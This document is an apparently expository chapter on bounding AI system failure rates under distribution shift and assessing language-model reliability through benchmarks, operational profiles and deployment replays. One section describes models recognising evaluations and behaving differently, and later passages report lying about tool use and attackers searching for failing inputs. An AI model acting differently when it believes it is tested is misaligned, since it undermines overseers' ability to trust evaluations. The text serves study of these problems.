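Moving from the first fleet to the taxi fleet raises the night share from 10% to 40%. This shift has a total variation distance of 0.3, a largest likelihood ratio of 4, a chi-square divergence of 1 and a Hellinger distance of 0.26. The detector's miss rate in the first fleet is q = 0.29%. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the worst case over the smallest set of each kind that contains the taxi fleet, ignoring sampling error.

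| Ambiguity set | What may change | What the assessor must assume | Effect on the bound | Bound for the taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Only the named mechanisms | Everything else stays fixed | Rises to the worst named change | 0.86% |
| Likelihood ratio | Frequencies | No input becomes more than S times as frequent | Multiplies q by S | 1.2% |
| Chi-square | Frequencies | The likelihood ratios have a variance of at most r | Adds √(r × q(1 − q)) | 5.7% |
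| Hellinger | Frequencies, plus a small share of new inputs | The distance is at most ρ | Adds about 2ρ² + 2.8ρ√q for small ρ | 16% |
| Total variation | Frequencies, plus a share of up to d of new inputs | The distance is at most d | Adds d | 30% |
| Wasserstein, randomised model | The inputs themselves, slightly | Correct answers stay fixed, and the system adds noise | Adds ψ(ε), plus any errors due to the noise | No useful bound |
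| Wasserstein, concave certificate | The inputs themselves, slightly | A limit on how fast the loss can grow | Adds the height of the curve at ε | No useful bound |

The parametric set gives the true miss rate, while total variation overstates it by a factor of 35. The Wasserstein sets are unsuitable because turning daytime pictures into night-time ones requires large changes. The Wasserstein sets would do better with the new camera, which the likelihood-ratio, chi-square and parametric sets exclude.

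An assessor can also combine two sets of distributions. Suppose that up to 40% of pedestrians appear at night, and that up to 0.5% of demands may be of a kind nobody has listed. The night-time share raises the miss rate to at most 0.86%. The unlisted demands, treated as a total variation distance of 0.005, add at most 0.5 percentage points. The miss rate is then guaranteed to be at most 1.36%, before sampling error, even if the system fails on every unlisted demand.

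## How large a shift should the guarantee cover, and does it hold on real data?

The assessor has to choose the size of the ambiguity set, such as the largest likelihood ratio or distance it allows. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of test demands. If the chi-square divergence between testing and deployment is at most 0.01, the worst-case failure rate in deployment is 0.4%. With a limit of 0.1 it is 1.1%, and with a limit of 1 it is 3.3%. Whether the system meets a target of 1% therefore depends as much on the chosen size as on the test results.

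The assessor cannot determine the size of the shift from the test results alone, because they come from the test distribution and not the deployment distribution. The pedestrian detector's test results are the same whether the developer then sells it to the first fleet or to the taxi fleet. The assessor needs other evidence, or an assumption about how deployment may differ from testing.

### Choosing the size

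An assessor with data from several sites or years can measure how much they differ. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) suggests using such measurements to estimate the size of the shift, which it says works well if the new environment differs in similar ways. Suppose the sites are like random draws from one population, and the tests come from one of them. The chance that the next site is further from the test site than all n earlier ones is then 1/(n + 1), which is 5% for 19 earlier sites but 20% for four. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea over time. It sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecast errors and penalises radii larger than necessary. Even a long record does not help with a change that has never happened before, such as a taxi service's first winter.

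Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, need no data from other sites. They assume that future inputs may shift about as much as parts of the existing data already differ from one another. Their method adjusts the prediction sets of conformal prediction in four steps:

1. Choose a direction in the input space, such as from bright to dark pictures. The direction can be random, or a regression can find the one along which errors grow fastest.
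2. Among all slices of the data along that direction that hold at least a given share, find the one where the prediction sets most often miss the correct answer.
3. Widen the sets until even that slice has the intended coverage. With random directions, do this for most of them, such as 95%.
4. Work out how large a shift the wider sets can absorb. This is the estimated radius.

The earlier network that estimates distances to pedestrians has errors of up to 2 metres by day and 6 metres at night, and its ordinary 90% margin was 1.93 metres. Half of the darkest fifth of the pictures were taken at night, so 90% coverage in that fifth requires a margin of 4.8 metres. That margin covers 98% of all the calibration pictures, so it keeps at least 90% coverage under any shift with a chi-square divergence of up to 0.33. It covers 92% of the taxi fleet's pictures.

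The method searches the data for places where the network performs poorly, so it cannot detect poor performance in snow if the data contain no snow. Cauchois and colleagues call the method well motivated "but still heuristic", and their proof that the regression finds the worst direction needs strong assumptions.

Unlabelled inputs from deployment help narrow down how large a shift the guarantee should cover. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) uses them to reweight the data for the change in input frequencies, and keeps an ambiguity set only for changes in the correct answers. For the pedestrian detector in the taxi fleet, reweighting gives a miss rate of 0.86%. If changes in the correct answers can add failures on at most 0.2% of each kind of input, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.06%. A single total variation set large enough for both changes would give a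 limit of about 30%. The assessor still has to guess the 0.2%, and estimated weights for whole images may be wrong.

For some changes, such as drift in a camera's brightness, engineers can read the size off a specification. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles limits that are themselves uncertain. For each numerical feature, the assessor gives a range and the probability that a shift stays within it, and the method sets the cost of moving that feature by one unit to

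−ln(1 − probability) / range.

If a thermometer is 95% certain to drift by at most 2 degrees, the cost is 1.5 per degree. If the limit is half a degree, the cost is 6 per degree, so the set allows much less movement. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) limits how far the distribution can shift and allows only directions that are likely in practice. Such limits are easy to check, but they cover only the changes somebody thought to list, so a limit on brightness does not rule out an increase in cyclists.

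Finally, the assessor can leave the size open and report the largest shift at which the claim still holds. *The s-value* (2021) measures the smallest shift that would change the sign of an estimate, for example from benefit to harm. It does this for any change in the distribution or for a change in one chosen variable. For the pedestrian detector, with a miss rate of 0.29% in the first fleet and a limit of 0.5%, the results would be:

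| What may change | Largest shift at which the claim holds |
|---|---|
| Only the share of pedestrians at night | From 10% to 21% |
| Any frequencies, by likelihood ratio | 1.7 |
| Any frequencies, by chi-square divergence | 0.0015 |
| Anything, by total variation | 0.0021 |

A fleet manager can compare 21% with the fleet's records, but would struggle to judge whether a total variation of 0.0021 is plausible. Reporting a breaking point means the assessor doesn't have to guess the size of the shift, but someone still has to decide whether the shift in deployment will stay below that point.

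### Why distances are hard to estimate

Measuring past shifts, or the shift to a new site, requires estimating the distance between two sets of inputs. Estimating the Wasserstein distance takes very large samples. In d dimensions, with d above 2, the error shrinks at the rate from the previous section, n^(−1/d) for n inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this factor is 0.05 in three dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) notes that the error of an ordinary average shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

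*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives the reason. The number of small balls needed to cover the distribution grows exponentially with the dimension, so balls around the n sampled inputs leave much of it uncovered. All the uncovered probability has to move at least the radius of a ball to reach a sampled input.

Two samples from the same distribution can therefore seem far apart. On average the measured distance is too large, so using it as the radius is cautious but gives a loose bound. The problem is milder if the inputs vary in only a few ways, as pictures from a fixed camera may. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that the convergence rate depends on this lower intrinsic dimension.

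Some other distances are easier to estimate. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) proves an estimation error of about 1/√n for a family of smoother distances, although the constant depends on the dimension. But these distances limit changes only in the averages of smooth functions, so they don't directly limit the change in failure rate, which is the average of an indicator that jumps from 0 to 1.

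Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, reduce the problem to one dimension by tracking how the shift changes the network's error scores, a single number per input. The shifts they cover can change every input slightly and a small share of inputs arbitrarily, including to inputs that never occurred in the tests. However, calculating an error score requires the correct answer. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tried a rule that measures the shift from the scores of labelled test data, and concede that it "cannot be deployed".

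### The second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found out how large a shift can be even when people try to avoid one. They repeated the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then the standard tests for image classifiers. They drew 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as before, and 10,000 ImageNet images from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Labellers followed the original instructions.

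Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on a new ImageNet test set. The best ImageNet classifier scored 82.9% on the original test set (95% confidence interval 82.5% to 83.2%) and 72.2% on the new one. Sampling error on the new sets was only about one point.

The last three columns of the table show the smallest ambiguity set of each kind that would have covered the new error rate, ignoring sampling error.

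| Classifier | Original error | New error | Likelihood ratio | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, best | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

All of these are lower limits on the true shift if the original error rates were accurate. Those rates might have been too low, because developers had tuned classifiers on the original test sets for years. Recht and colleagues think this explains little of the drop in accuracy, because the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed and the more accurate ones generally lost less accuracy.

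Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet accuracy drop to how Recht and colleagues matched the new pictures to the old. They had matched on the share of workers who accepted a picture's label, which indicates how easy the picture is but is noisy with only ten workers per picture. Flickr candidates were generally harder than ImageNet pictures, so a high share for a candidate was often due to chance. When 40 workers judged each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 percentage points remained unexplained.

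The correction explains the shift but doesn't reduce it, because the new pictures really were harder. An assessor who uses a noisy measurement to match tests to deployment can make the same mistake.

### Robust prediction sets on the new images

Cauchois and colleagues tried their method on the new CIFAR-10 set and on another version of the new ImageNet set. They trained a network on 70% of the original data and calibrated it on the rest. Ordinary conformal prediction covered only 88% on CIFAR-10, against a target of 95%, and 80% on ImageNet, against a target of 90%, so it missed the correct answer at least twice as often as intended. The robust prediction sets consistently contained the correct answer more often and were not much larger. This is encouraging because the method searches for shifts towards a subset of the old data, while the new pictures came from a fresh collection.

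In another experiment, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01 and used nine data sets on which a model predicts a number. They created shifts by giving some inputs more weight, and the radius was about the median size of these shifts. On five data sets, the robust intervals kept average coverage above the 95% target where ordinary intervals had failed. The reported divergences on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all above the radius, so the guarantee did not strictly apply, but the shifts were not the worst ones of their size. The shifts were larger on the other four data sets, and the paper names only one of these that kept its coverage.

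The same radius would have been too small for the photographs. By the chi-square formula, a divergence of 0.01 can raise a 5% miss rate only to about 7%, but the rate on the new CIFAR-10 set was 12%.

### Corrupted images in 2026

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared several methods on ImageNet pictures corrupted with noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated a network on 1,000 clean pictures and tested it on 49,000 other pictures with these corruptions. The target was at least 90% coverage in at least 90% of trials.

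A label's error score is 1 minus the probability that the network gives it. The ordinary method takes the 90th percentile of the correct labels' scores in the calibration data as a threshold, and returns every label with a score up to that threshold. To allow for the shift, Long and colleagues assumed that any score might rise by 0.002 and that a further 2% of pictures might change arbitrarily. They compared three ways of raising the threshold:

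- The method of Aolaritei and colleagues takes about the 92nd percentile and adds 0.002.
- A stricter conformal method takes about the 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error in the calibration data, and adds 0.002.
- A distributionally robust method takes the 92nd percentile and adds 0.022, most of it for sampling error.

The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur.

| Method | Average coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median number of labels | Trials that returned all 1,000 labels |
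|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Aolaritei and colleagues | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Stricter conformal | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

Scores cannot exceed 1, so adding a fixed amount can push the threshold above every possible score. The set then contains all 1,000 labels, so it always includes the correct label but does nothing to narrow down the answer.

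These results benefited from tuning that an assessor could not do before deployment. Long and colleagues chose the allowances so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues would just reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity. With the same allowances, the stricter conformal method met the target at the two mildest levels of all three kinds of damage, but missed it as the damage grew. Under the heaviest noise, the ordinary method's coverage fell to 50%. At the highest severity, the distributionally robust method still reached 90% coverage in roughly 40% of trials, but only by returning useless sets.

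The methods did better on driving data, where the task was to draw a circle containing a vehicle's position six seconds later. A circle calibrated in the ordinary way on vehicles going straight had a radius of 20.3 metres and contained only 67% of turning vehicles. The stricter conformal method, set to allow every error to grow by 8 metres, gave a radius of 31.1 metres and 92% coverage. A radius of 29.7 metres would have been just enough for 90%, so this bound was only slightly loose. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, so any allowance for that shift would have been unnecessary. Long and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate the size of the shift from data and account for the estimate's error in the guarantee.

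### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

A bound that is far too high can be useless for a decision. A buyer who believed the total variation bound of 30% for the taxi fleet would reject a detector that might be good enough. Ai and Ren similarly call sets that treat all changes alike "overly conservative". Robustness also has a drawback even if no shift occurs, which *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* compares to an insurance premium.

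Defenders of worst-case bounds can reply that an ordinary confidence bound also has an ambiguity set, but one of size zero, because it assumes no shift. Developers rarely state this assumption, so they rarely have to defend it. It can be unrealistic, as the second ImageNet test set shows. The researchers copied the original procedure as closely as they could, yet the chi-square divergence was still at least 0.08. For a system that fails on 0.1% of test demands, the worst-case failure rate at that divergence is about 1%. The worst case may never happen, but a developer who claims 0.1% should be able to explain why it won't.

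For rare failures, a bound based on a general distance is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate. Sets based on named groups can be tight enough for a decision. Octadion and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to associate waterbirds with water. With one threshold for all pictures, its prediction sets contained the correct label for 89% of pictures overall but only 51% of waterbirds on land, which made up 2.5% of the calibration data. A deployment with only waterbirds on land would have a likelihood ratio of 40, and a general bound on the miss rate for that ratio would be 100%. When they set a separate threshold for each of the four combinations of bird and background, average coverage in the worst group rose to 86–88% across their experiments, which included a second data set of faces. Separate thresholds protect against any mix of the listed groups, but they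 require labelled examples from every group and do not protect against unlisted groups.

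## Can a language model be given an operational profile?

Separate thresholds worked for the waterbird classifier because its pictures fell into four known groups. People ask language models for almost anything, from poems to tax advice, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks, let alone their frequencies. Zhao therefore doesn't look for one profile of the whole model. He argues that reliability is specific to a group of users under particular conditions, and that an assessor may be able to describe those users and conditions well enough to test a claim.

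### A claim about billing disputes

Zhao's example is an invented customer-support service. The model reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answers questions about bills and can recommend passing the case to a human, but it cannot change the account. The company accepts a version of the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%.

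Each demand is a whole conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an answer, the model refers the case to a human, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a set length. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and false reports that a dispute is resolved, but not awkward phrasing. The claim covers one configuration of the service, including the model's instructions and the way it retrieves documents.

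In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company can't accept the service. Twelve serious failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,450 conversations in total to bring the bound below 2.5%.

The oracle is harder to specify for a language model than for a reactor. Human raters disagree, and a language model used as a judge may favour longer answers or answers it wrote itself. If the judge misses a third of the serious failures at random, a measured rate of 1.8% means a true rate of 2.7%, which is over the limit. Zhao suggests that experts check a sample of cases to estimate the judge's errors. He presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has tested the complete method on a real service.

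### What error bars on benchmarks leave out

Developers usually report a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends adding a standard error. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

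√(s(1 − s)/n).

For a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, this is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 1.3 points either way.

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, which provide less information than the same number of independent questions. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 when he allowed for the groups. The benchmark therefore provided about as much information as 700 independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

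Asking each question several times also helps by averaging out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance.

With these corrections, the error bar correctly measures sampling error. But the sampled population is an unspecified set of questions that the benchmark might have included, and a company's customers may ask quite different ones. The error bar therefore describes uncertainty about Q_test and does not account for the difference between Q_test and Q.

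### HIP-LLM step by step

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put the operational profile into the calculation explicitly. Their method, HIP-LLM, has six steps:

1. Sort tasks into domains and subdomains. In the experiments, the coding domain contained basic Python exercises and data-science problems. The reasoning domain contained yes/no questions about short passages and multiple-choice questions from school reading exams.
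2. Run tasks from each subdomain, each in a fresh session, and count the successes.
3. Combine the counts with a prior. Subdomains in the same domain share part of their prior, so results in one affect the estimate for the other. Separate domains do not affect each other.
4. Repeat the calculation for a whole set of priors, because an assessor can rarely justify a single one.
5. Multiply each subdomain's success probability by its share of use and add the products. The sum, p, is the probability of success on the next task.
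6. Calculate the chance of n failure-free tasks in a row, which is p^n averaged over the remaining uncertainty about p. Report the lowest and highest results across the priors.

Suppose a model passes 18 of 20 tasks in a single subdomain, and each prior counts as ten earlier tasks with six to nine successes. The estimated success probability is between 24/30 and 27/30, or 80% and 90%, and the chance of ten successes in a row is between 15% and 40%. After 1,800 passes in 2,000 tasks, the same priors put the chance of ten in a row between 34% and 35%. Each end of these ranges is an average, so the ranges aren't confidence intervals.

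The set of priors also needs checking. To express a belief that average reliability is between 80% and 90%, the paper lets parameter a range from 8 to 18 and parameter b from 2 to 4. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so the set also includes a mean of 67%, when a is 8 and b is 4.

### How far the task mix moves the answer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the share of exam questions in the reasoning domain and kept the test results fixed. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions and 55.2% of the exam questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The paper shows the effect as curves, but weighting these scores directly gives the following success rates.

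| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% (share in the test data) | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The change of mix moves GPT-4o's success rate by more than 28 points. The 95% margin on a pooled test of about 6,800 of these questions would be only 1.1 points either way by Miller's formula. The same change cuts GPT-4o's chance of ten correct answers in a row from 26% to 0.5%, and Sonnet's from 33% to 19%. A buyer would see little difference between the two models if its users mostly ask yes/no questions, but a large one if they mostly ask exam questions.

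Some of the paper's other results are less dependable. It reports that each of the four tested models has an 80% to 87% chance of success on the next task from the full mix, and it ranks GPT-4o second. But the paper's own scores and weights give GPT-4o about 68%, the lowest of the four. In a simulation with known answers, two of HIP-LLM's published median estimates lie outside their 90% intervals. The weighted sum is sound, but an assessor should recalculate these figures before relying on them.

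The weights in these experiments are also placeholders. The reasoning domain makes up 85% of the full mix only because its two data sets are larger. The method covers only tasks that start in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that retains information from earlier sessions.

### Teams of models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* extends HIP-LLM to teams. In its November 2026 case study, three models read the same saved web page about a chemical and list its official hazard warnings. A voting program keeps each warning that at least two models report.

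In 37 runs, one of the three models failed, and the vote produced the right answer in 36 of them. In the other run, a server error removed one model's answer and one of the remaining two missed a warning. Even so, the team was not clearly better than its best member. The estimated chance of ten failure-free tasks was 53% to 70% for the team and 69% to 99.5% for the best model alone. The team's estimate combines the three models' separate results and assumes that the models fail independently. It is somewhat pessimistic, because independence predicts about three runs in which the two weaker models both fail, and there were none. An estimate based on the team's votes was 60% to 89%.

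The sample of nine chemicals, which the researchers picked for convenience, is too small to settle the comparison. When each chemical counts as one test, the team's estimated failure probability is 5% to 41%, which largely overlaps with the best model's 0.4% to 34%.

The profile is also an assumption, with 20% of requests concerning chemicals with a single warning and 80% concerning chemicals with several. Letting the single-warning share vary from 5% to 35% widens the range for the team's failure probability from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of that width still comes from the limited test results. The mix matters more for the weakest model, which never failed on single-warning chemicals but failed on 43% of runs for those with several. For that model alone, the same variation gives failure rates from 28% to 41%.

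Replacing the declared shares with measured ones is also difficult in practice. The number of warnings is part of the answer, so a company can't sort its incoming requests into these classes without already knowing the answers. The paper suggests sorting by something visible in the request instead, such as the size of the molecule.

### What usage data could supply

Developers have begun to publish data on how people use their models. OpenAI has released a report on the use of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Clio system collects statistics, with privacy safeguards, on the tasks people bring to Claude. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the OpenAI report close in spirit to an operational profile. The report could replace data-set sizes as a source of weights, at least for broad kinds of task.

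Broad categories of use aren't enough for most claims. GPT-4o's two reasoning scores differ by 36 points, although both tests involve reading a passage and answering a question. If a usage report put both under "reading comprehension", the assessor couldn't choose between a success rate of 59% and one of 87%. Figures for all users of a chatbot are also averages, and the billing company's customers are unlikely to match them.

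Zhao names three further gaps in deployment records:

- **Privacy.** Finer classes require details about users and their conversations that a company may not be allowed to keep or share.
- **Rare tasks.** Important kinds of task may appear in the records only a few times, if at all.
- **Selective feedback.** Users report only some failures, and some of their complaints concern good answers.

Selective feedback can badly distort an estimate. Suppose 2% of answers are failures, and users complain about 10% of the failures and 0.5% of the good answers. Users then complain about 0.69% of all answers, which is about a third of the true failure rate, and most of those complaints are about good answers. Users are also likely to miss plausible mistakes on difficult questions, as people asked to check models' answers did in an experiment Zhao cites.

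Zhao suggests remedies familiar from conventional software. An assessor can collect extra data on rare but serious tasks, use data from one user group to inform estimates for similar groups, and give a range of frequencies where a single figure would be a guess. He judges a finished profile by whether it helps predict failures in later use.

### One task in many wordings

Even an exact list of task frequencies leaves out how people phrase each task. A calculator treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum, but a language model may answer two versions of a question differently. Zhao cites a 2024 paper by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. He therefore adds a second distribution for how users word each task, which has the same role as the perturbation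 distribution around a picture.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect in current models. Their benchmark has 136 groups of four similar prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each model answered every prompt six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got only 86% of groups entirely right.

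| Model | Single try | All 16 answers in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on 97.8% of single attempts. If repeated attempts at the same prompt were independent, 16 would all succeed only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the model tends to fail the same prompts every time. It has a 97.5% chance of answering a prompt correctly four times in a row, barely below its single-attempt rate. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals little about the model's other mistakes, so an assessor shouldn't count the repeats as separate demands.

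Similar prompts are much closer to being separate demands. If failures on the four prompts in a group were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would get 90% of groups entirely right, close to the actual 92.4%. For the twelve best models, the correlation within groups was 0.09 to 0.20, so the 544 prompts provide about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. This low correlation also means that a pass on one wording is weak evidence that the model will pass another. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, although they rarely failed the other three.

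These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development and weighted every version equally. To estimate its own failure rate, a company would need to know how its customers phrase their questions, since a model that fails one wording in four will do little harm if hardly anyone uses that wording.

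### When a model recognises a test

Every claim based on sampled tests assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Unlike a reactor protection system, a language model may react to being tested. Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe models that sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or just differently, than it would with a real user.

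Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and they support a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. The assessor usually can't tell which 300 they are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

A model can recognise tests because test inputs differ from real ones. It has only its input to go on, including its instructions, the earlier conversation and the results from its tools. If tests were exact copies of real demands in all these respects, the model could not tell them apart. A model that can do so is in effect a classifier, and its success gives a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions. If it flags half of the tests as tests but only 2% of real conversations, the total variation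 distance is at least 0.48.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to remove this difference by testing new models on real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same check on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

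In these replays, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

The team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as producing sexual content or lying about its use of tools, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. It also applied the method to earlier models after the fact. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For prohibited content whose real rate had changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts.

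For GPT-5.4, a simpler method did about as well overall as the replays. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Its forecasts were worse than the replays' in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no worse. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours this assumption. Where a rate had changed by at least half, the replays were closer in eight of 11 categories. That result is more useful for safety, because developers most need a warning when a rate has changed.

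The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless web search as if the search tool were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, the team also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, so that users' requests were the same. The largest errors remained. They came mainly from differences between the replay and the live system, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in real use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these forecasts, changes in users' requests between models mattered less than the parts of a demand that the replay didn't reproduce.

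The comparison with real traffic doesn't test the oracle, because the same model judged the replies before and after release. If it misses half of all lies about tools both times, the forecast and the outcome will still agree. The sample also leaves out business customers, programmers who use the model through their own software, conversations with attached files and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results provide little evidence about these groups.

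Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with earlier OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Even so, forecasts for five recent models were wrong by a factor of only three or four on average. About 95% were within a factor of 11, so if the forecast is ten cases per 100,000, the actual number could be anywhere from about one to 110. Such forecasts can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are too imprecise for most numerical claims. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, because WildChat contains hardly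 any such tasks.

The billing company could replay its own customers' conversations, which fit its claim much better than ChatGPT traffic or WildChat. But a replay tests only one reply of the whole conversation that the claim covers. If 0.4% of replies contain a serious failure and a conversation has five replies on average, at most 2% of conversations contain one, which is within the 2.5% limit before allowing for sampling error. This calculation assumes customers would have written the same messages to the new model as to the old one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early trials that simulated several turns, but their aim was to forecast misbehaviour per reply. To find out how often the new model falsely reports a dispute as resolved after a long argument, the company would have to test complete conversations, with simulated customers or in a limited trial with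 real ones.

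## How long does a claim stay valid after release?

A claim can be correct on the day of release and wrong six months later. The inputs may drift, users may respond to the system, the developer may update it or move it to other hardware, or attackers may look for inputs on which it fails.

### What can end a claim

Drift is the easiest of these to plan for. A profile built from a full year of logs already includes seasonal changes, such as more pedestrians in the dark in winter. If a change is slow, the profile stays roughly right for a time, and an ambiguity set extends that time. For example, a claim that covers any night share up to 40% holds until the share passes 40%. Drift can change more than frequencies. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that a flu season changes how many patients have a disease,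 while mutations and vaccines change the symptoms of those who do. For language models, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds changes in the documents a model retrieves, its tools and its rules for refusing requests.

Users can change their behavior in response to a system, so conditions after release can differ from those in testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note that better automation probably makes supervising drivers less able to take over when needed. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99% of these mistakes, leaving one accident per million miles. If an update halves the mistake rate but the driver relaxes and corrects only 95%, the accident rate rises to 2.5 per million miles, even though tests of the software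 alone would show an improvement. In lending, Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, list feedback from a model's own decisions among the causes of drift.

Moving a network to other hardware can change its answers even if its weights stay the same, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran a medical language model in a standard setup and then split it across two graphics processors. Its outputs differed on 26% of 48,622 ordinary questions from one collection and on 46% of 16,407 from another. They did not check which outputs were correct, so the failure rate may have changed much less, but an assessor could not assume the old test results still applied.

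In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues searched for invisible characters that would make the two setups disagree when added to a question. The search succeeded every time for the same model on questions from two other collections. Attackers similarly choose inputs because the system fails on them. Suppose a service fails on one demand in a million, and an attacker finds a failing input and sends it until it makes up 1% of traffic. Q then rises from 0.0001% to about 1%. Adding last year's attacks to the profile helps only against attackers who repeat them. A determined attacker sees what the developer has blocked and looks for something else, so the input frequencies depend on the defence.

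The assessor can still bound the effect of attacks by treating them like the unlisted demands in the earlier guarantee. If attackers send at most 0.5% of all demands, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to Q, even if every attack succeeds. The operator has to enforce that limit, for example by restricting how many requests each customer can send.

### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

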